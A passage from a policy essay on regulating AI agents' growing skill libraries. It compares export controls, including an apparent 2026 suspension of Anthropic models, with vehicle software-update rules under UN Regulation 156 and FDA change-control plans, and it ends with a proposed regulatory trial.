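The developer could also keep the library on an American server and let the foreign customer's agent use it there. BIS has long advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user can't download it and receives no code or controlled technology. Under that advice, the customer could use all 3,000 skills without any export, provided the scaffold ran them on the server and returned only results. If the scaffold copied a skill's text to the customer's machine, it would be exporting the skill.

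### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government departed from that advice on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for an activity. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

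The suspension rested on export authority. The letter relied on Commerce's powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licences when an item might reach military-intelligence users. The government was reacting to a reported way to bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

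A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Mayer Brown sees two new claims in the letter. It treated a model itself as a controlled item, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, and it treated access over the internet as an export. The letter also did not identify any item for whose development, production or use the models were necessary, as the definition of technology requires. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The case may be moot because Commerce withdrew the directive after 18 days.

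The directive covered two families of models but not the tools or skills people used with them. Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A foreign user with a private library of network routines could have used it with Opus 4.8 the same day.

A letter about a library could have a stronger legal basis than this one. The military-intelligence rule covers any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, and sending a copy of a library abroad is an export under BIS's oldest and narrowest reading of the term. Commerce could therefore order a company not to send a particular library to a particular customer without a licence. A worldwide ban would be as open to challenge as Anthropic's, because the rule concerns users in named countries.

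### Rented chips and the bills on remote access

The rule that removed 4E091 is mainly about hardware. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

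The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia A100 scores about 5,000 (312 × 16), so the limit equals roughly 2,400 of these chips. At full speed, they would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but only a little over two hours to do the 6 × 10^21 operations that went into the running example's library.

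The limit therefore makes it harder to train a frontier model on rented chips but does almost nothing to stop a Chinese company from filling a skill library. The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight report that it applies to a data centre whose customer trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. It is less certain that the rule applies when the customer fills a skill library for a restricted company, since all the examples concern models.

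The rule covers changes of use, which would be a useful feature for stores. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts renting them to restricted companies above the limit, it needs authorisation for that change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre can notice the change by counting its chips and checking who rents them, but no similarly simple count shows when a library has become dangerous.

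BIS's power to impose all of this is uncertain. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

That bill has not passed. It would let BIS regulate remote access to any item subject to the EAR, according to Mayer Brown. A private skill library on an American server is arguably such an item, so the bill could close the gap for libraries that customers use without downloading. BIS would still have to write a rule covering them.

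The other bills concern chips. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would put a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that in late November lawmakers were trying to add parts of this act and of the Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts to the annual defence bill. The Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions.

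### Whether to control stores

The government's argument for controlling models applies to stores too. As *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents it, the case for the suspension is that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A tested library of attack procedures is also intangible and has both civilian and military uses. A foreign agency that obtains one skips months of trial and error, much as it would skip the training run by obtaining weights.

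Enforcement would be much harder than for weights. If each entry takes up 10 kilobytes, the whole library is 30 megabytes, while a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a company capped outgoing traffic from its servers at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy the weights but only five minutes to copy the library. The library also keeps changing, so an exporter could classify one version and send a different one a few days later. And a foreign company that was refused a copy could cheaply build its own.

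BIS has already had trouble defining which hacking tools to control. It proposed controls on intrusion software in 2015, and security researchers objected that the wording would cover ordinary work, such as reporting a flaw to a company in another country. The rule that took effect in 2022 included the exceptions for vulnerability reports and incident response. A control on skill libraries would need similar exceptions, and most of the routines in the running example would probably qualify for them or fall outside the control.

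Free speech is the other obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Many skills are instructions in plain English, which look even more like ordinary speech. A licence requirement also stops speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. A company selling a private skill library to one foreign customer would also have a weaker speech claim than someone posting the same text online.

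These objections are strong against a general licence requirement for skills or memories. They are weaker against a letter about one unpublished library and one suspicious buyer, because the letter needs no new category on the control list and doesn't restrict anyone else. But Commerce has to know about the library before it can write the letter, and no export rule requires the company to run the hazardous-capability tests or report a score of 45%.

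## Approving products that change after sale: vehicle software updates

Cars, like skill libraries, can keep changing after an official check, because carmakers now send new software to cars that people already own. In the EU, the UK, Japan and other countries that follow the UN's vehicle rules, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The approval covers every vehicle of that type, but a later software update can leave drivers with a car that no authority has checked.

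Under UN Regulation 156, the authority approves both the vehicle and the maker's procedure for updating the vehicle's software. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 (UN Economic Commission for Europe, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) said that makers needed to update software throughout a vehicle's life and wanted to add functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. The EU was also concerned that an update to one system might affect other approved systems, according to IGARR's *Vehicle type approval framework regulation updated* (2022).

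### How Regulation 156 works

The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for checking, sending and recording updates. Under Glama's unofficial English copy of *UN Regulation No. 156*, the certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can recheck the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate. It also tests a vehicle to confirm that the maker has done what its documents describe. If the certificate expires, the authority's existing approvals of vehicle types remain valid.

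A car has separate approvals for steering, braking and other systems, each under its own UN regulation. The maker can give the software behind each approval a Regulation X Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the regulation's number. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated working proposal on RXSWIN implementation* gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79. The steering identifier, RX79SWIN, represents all the software that contributes to the approved steering characteristics.

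The maker must change the RXSWIN when new software leads to an extended or new approval. A small repair that doesn't affect the approval gets a new version number but keeps its RXSWIN. Inspectors can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port, and the maker keeps a register linking it to the exact software versions and their checksums.

Before sending an update, the maker has to assess whether it will change any of the measurements or settings that the authority relied on, whether it adds or enables a function that was missing when the authority approved the vehicle, and whether the old test results still cover the car. The maker has to compare the updated car with the one that the authority approved, not with the previous version. Ten small updates that together create a new function should therefore count as adding one, even if none of them would alone.

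Suppose a maker writes an update that lets its lane-keeping system work at higher speeds. The maker records that the update affects the steering approval and that the old tests no longer cover the car, then notifies the authority. The authority can accept the existing documents or require a further test report. If it extends the approval, the maker assigns a new RX79SWIN and sends the update to compatible cars. If the update only rearranged the music player, the maker could record that it affects no approval and send it without asking the authority.

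For every update, the maker records the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. It also records the target vehicles and their software before and after the update. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The maker must keep the documents supporting an approval available for at least ten years after it stops producing that vehicle type.

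### Dates and the cybersecurity rule

The EU made Regulation 156 compulsory in stages, which the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2022) sets out:

- From 6 July 2022, it bound new vehicle types whose makers could change approved characteristics by updating cars after registration.
- From 7 July 2024, nobody could register a new vehicle of that kind without the approval, and all new mass-produced types had to comply.
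- From 7 July 2026, newly registered mass-produced vehicles had to comply even if their type was an old one.
- From 7 July 2029, the same will apply to vehicles that start as a bare chassis and become, for example, delivery vans.

The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* omits the 2024 registration date from its list and limits the 2026 date to vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics.

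Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. It requires the maker to have a second management system, for finding and reducing the risk of attack. This helps keep out changes made by attackers, whereas Regulation 156 governs the changes a maker intends. An agent's store needs both kinds of protection because attackers can alter it through memory poisoning.

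Regulation 155 also makes the vehicle maker responsible for managing its suppliers' risks. The Vehicle Certification Agency explains that only the maker can obtain approval, so it has to identify those risks and pass security requirements on to its suppliers, for example by contract. *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, confirms that the risk assessment covers parts from the whole supply chain. A similar rule for agents would make the company that sells an agent responsible for the memory service it rents.

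Regulators are still working out how to use the identification numbers. The UN forum that writes these rules has adopted an amended version of Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend document WP.29/2025/142*. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), would add provisions on the numbers to 13 regulations, including those for braking and steering. The carmakers' association doubted that every regulation needed them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of regulations relevant to software updates* (2026). It is also unclear whether an authority that didn't grant the approval can see the maker's register.

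### The American approach: sell first, recall later

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The United States does not recognise UN type approvals, according to Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicles after sale, and makers must recall those with safety defects.

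Tesla's recall of December 2023, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), shows how this works for software. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas were using Autosteer, a steering-assistance feature, near stationary emergency vehicles. AARP reports that the agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes and focused on 322 of them. NHTSA was concerned that Autosteer did too little to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 vehicles to settle the matter.

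The remedy was a free wireless update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had installed it on 1,917,593 vehicles, or 94.4%, by the July 2024 report. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), filed in January, puts the figure at 2,007,492, or 98.8%. These figures do not measure whether drivers paid more attention. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a separate inquiry that the agency opened in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate.

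A provider that keeps a skill library on its own servers could withdraw a dangerous entry at least as quickly as Tesla sent its update. Finding the problem took much longer, since 28 months passed between the start of NHTSA's investigation and the recall. In that time, the library in the running example would gain about 14,000 entries, at about 500 a month. NHTSA also had crashes to study, whereas frontier AI laws aim to prevent disasters, so regulators can't wait for one to happen before they act.

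### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves many medical devices before sale, including software that uses AI to read scans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can ask the agency to approve some future changes along with the device. The company then doesn't need a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

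According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan describes the changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. For instance, a company whose software detects fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. It could promise to test each version on 2,000 fresh images and release it only if it finds at least 95% of the fractures. If the company later wanted the software to look for tumours, that change would fall outside the plan, and the company would probably have to apply again.

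The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current version in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the December version widened the draft's scope from machine learning to AI in general. The FDA has also proposed similar plans for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

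This approach suits a growing library better than the vehicle rule does. A carmaker knows what an update contains when it classifies it, but nobody knows in advance what an agent will save. A developer could still set out in advance how it will test the library and what result would stop it from releasing more entries. The EU AI Act allows something similar for planned changes to high-risk systems.

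Such a plan is harder to write for a general agent than for a medical device, which has a stated purpose. The fracture software is dangerous only if it misses fractures or reports ones that aren't there, and the plan can set a limit on those errors. A general agent has no stated purpose, so its developer would have to choose which dangers to measure. The hazardous-capability tests in the running example could measure hacking ability, but they would not detect a library that had become good at running social media campaigns.

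### The running example under vehicle rules

The table applies the parts of Regulation 156 to the running example. The 15% limit is invented too.

| Part of the rule | For a car | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | Steering that meets Regulation 79 | A product that passes no more than 15% of the hazardous-capability tests |
| Identification | An RXSWIN linked to software versions and checksums | A number linked to checksums of the model, scaffold, tool list and library |
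| Who classifies a change | The maker, under procedures the authority has audited | The developer, which runs the scaffold and keeps the library |
| When the authority must approve it | An update affects approved characteristics | The product might exceed 15%, or the old tests no longer represent it |
| Records | Purpose, effects and target vehicles of each update | New entries, the sessions that produced them and the customers who received them |
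| Undoing a change | The previous version or a safe state | An earlier copy of the library, or the agent without any library |

The first row is the hardest to fill in because no frontier AI law sets a maximum score on any test of dangerous capability, whereas Regulation 79 sets requirements for a car's steering. A developer could number and record every version of its library and still have no legal limit to check new versions against.

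With a limit in place, some changes would be easy to classify. Merging two duplicate entries would need no test. Adding a tool that reaches the internet, switching on a memory feature or saving the first routine for scanning a network would need one, because each would let the product do something the approved version could not. The 500 new entries in an ordinary month would be harder to classify, because the developer would have to run the tests to find out whether they mattered together.

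Regulation 156's practice of comparing updated versions with the approved product would be valuable here. If the score rises steadily from 10% to 45% over six months, it rises by almost 6 points a month. The formula that gives 22 tasks for detecting the whole rise gives over 500 for reliably detecting one month's rise, but only about 75 for detecting the rise from release day to month three. A developer that compared each month's version only with the previous month's could find no clear change six times in a row.

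The developer could also add to the library through monthly updates. The scaffold would hold new entries until the developer had tested the whole product with them, and the developer would then release them together. Each release would have a date, a checksum and a test result, so the authority would know what it had approved. However, customers would wait up to a month for a routine that already works. An agent could keep a customer's own routine available to that customer in the meantime, but part of the library would then grow without testing.

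### Where the comparison breaks down

The regulation defines a software update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version. Its definition of software includes data and instructions, which fits a skill library reasonably well. But the maker assembles a package and decides to send it, whereas an agent might save a new routine at any time without anyone noticing. For a shared library, the waiting area would return that decision to the maker.

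Private libraries are a more serious problem. A carmaker has to track different versions of its hardware and software, but it designed all of them. If 100,000 customers each have a private library, there could be 100,000 versions of the agent that nobody designed, and testing each one on 75 tasks a month would take 7.5 million test runs a month. The developer could instead test a sample, or build the most dangerous library it can and seek approval for the agent with that library. If the agent stayed under the limit with that library, individual libraries would matter less. Otherwise, the authority would have to refuse approval or restrict what the agent may save.

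Vehicle rules also depend on the maker being able to identify which systems an update affects. Engineers know which programs control the steering, but the EU still worried about unexpected effects on other systems. A developer can't trace the effects of a change to a skill library in the same way, because the model can combine any entry with any other.

Another difference is that car owners usually want safety updates. Tesla's recall addressed misuse by inattentive drivers, and better warnings can help them. But someone using an agent to break into networks would refuse a safer skill library or keep a copy of the old one.

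The system also depends on the company needing approval. A carmaker cannot sell cars without approval, so the authority can see its procedures and insist on changes. A volunteer who gives away an agent framework has no sales to lose. Regulation 155's method of passing duties to suppliers works for a memory service that a large company pays, but not for a free skill written by a stranger.

Even where all of this works, the carmaker decides first whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. The authority audits the procedure and can inspect the records, but a carmaker that misjudges an update may release it without the authority knowing. Developers would probably make more honest mistakes with skill libraries, because the effects of changes are harder to predict. An authority could therefore require tests at fixed intervals, whatever the developer concludes.

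### Who has proposed it, and what a trial would have to show

There seems to be no published proposal to apply Regulation 156 to agents' memories or skill libraries. The closest is Nannini and colleagues' plan for regular snapshots, designed for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The FDA's plans already apply to AI, but only in devices with a defined medical use. The argument for copying the vehicle rule is therefore that the problems are similar, and a regulator would need evidence from a trial.

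A shared library on one provider's servers would be the easiest place to start. Each week, the provider would classify the new entries as harmless or as needing a test, and record its reasons. An independent tester would then test every release without knowing the classification. The main result would be how often the provider called a release harmless when the test score had risen by more than an agreed amount.

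The trial would have to be fairly long. If the tester found no mistakes in six releases that the provider had called harmless, the true error rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 such releases without a mistake, which is more than a year of weekly releases. Combining releases from several providers would be faster, but the result would describe the group and could hide one careless company.

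The provider would also have to show that it can undo a change. The tester could secretly mark one entry as dangerous and measure how long the provider took to find every customer who had it, remove it and confirm that the agent still worked. This would be a stricter test than Tesla's completion figures, because it would check the product after the remedy. For private libraries, the tester would need to check whether results from a sample of customers predicted other customers' scores.

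Some providers in the trial should follow a simpler rule, running a full test every three months without classifying changes. If testing this way revealed dangerous rises in capability nearly as early and cost less, regulators would have little reason to copy the vehicle system's classification procedure. They would still need version records to know which library the tester had tested.
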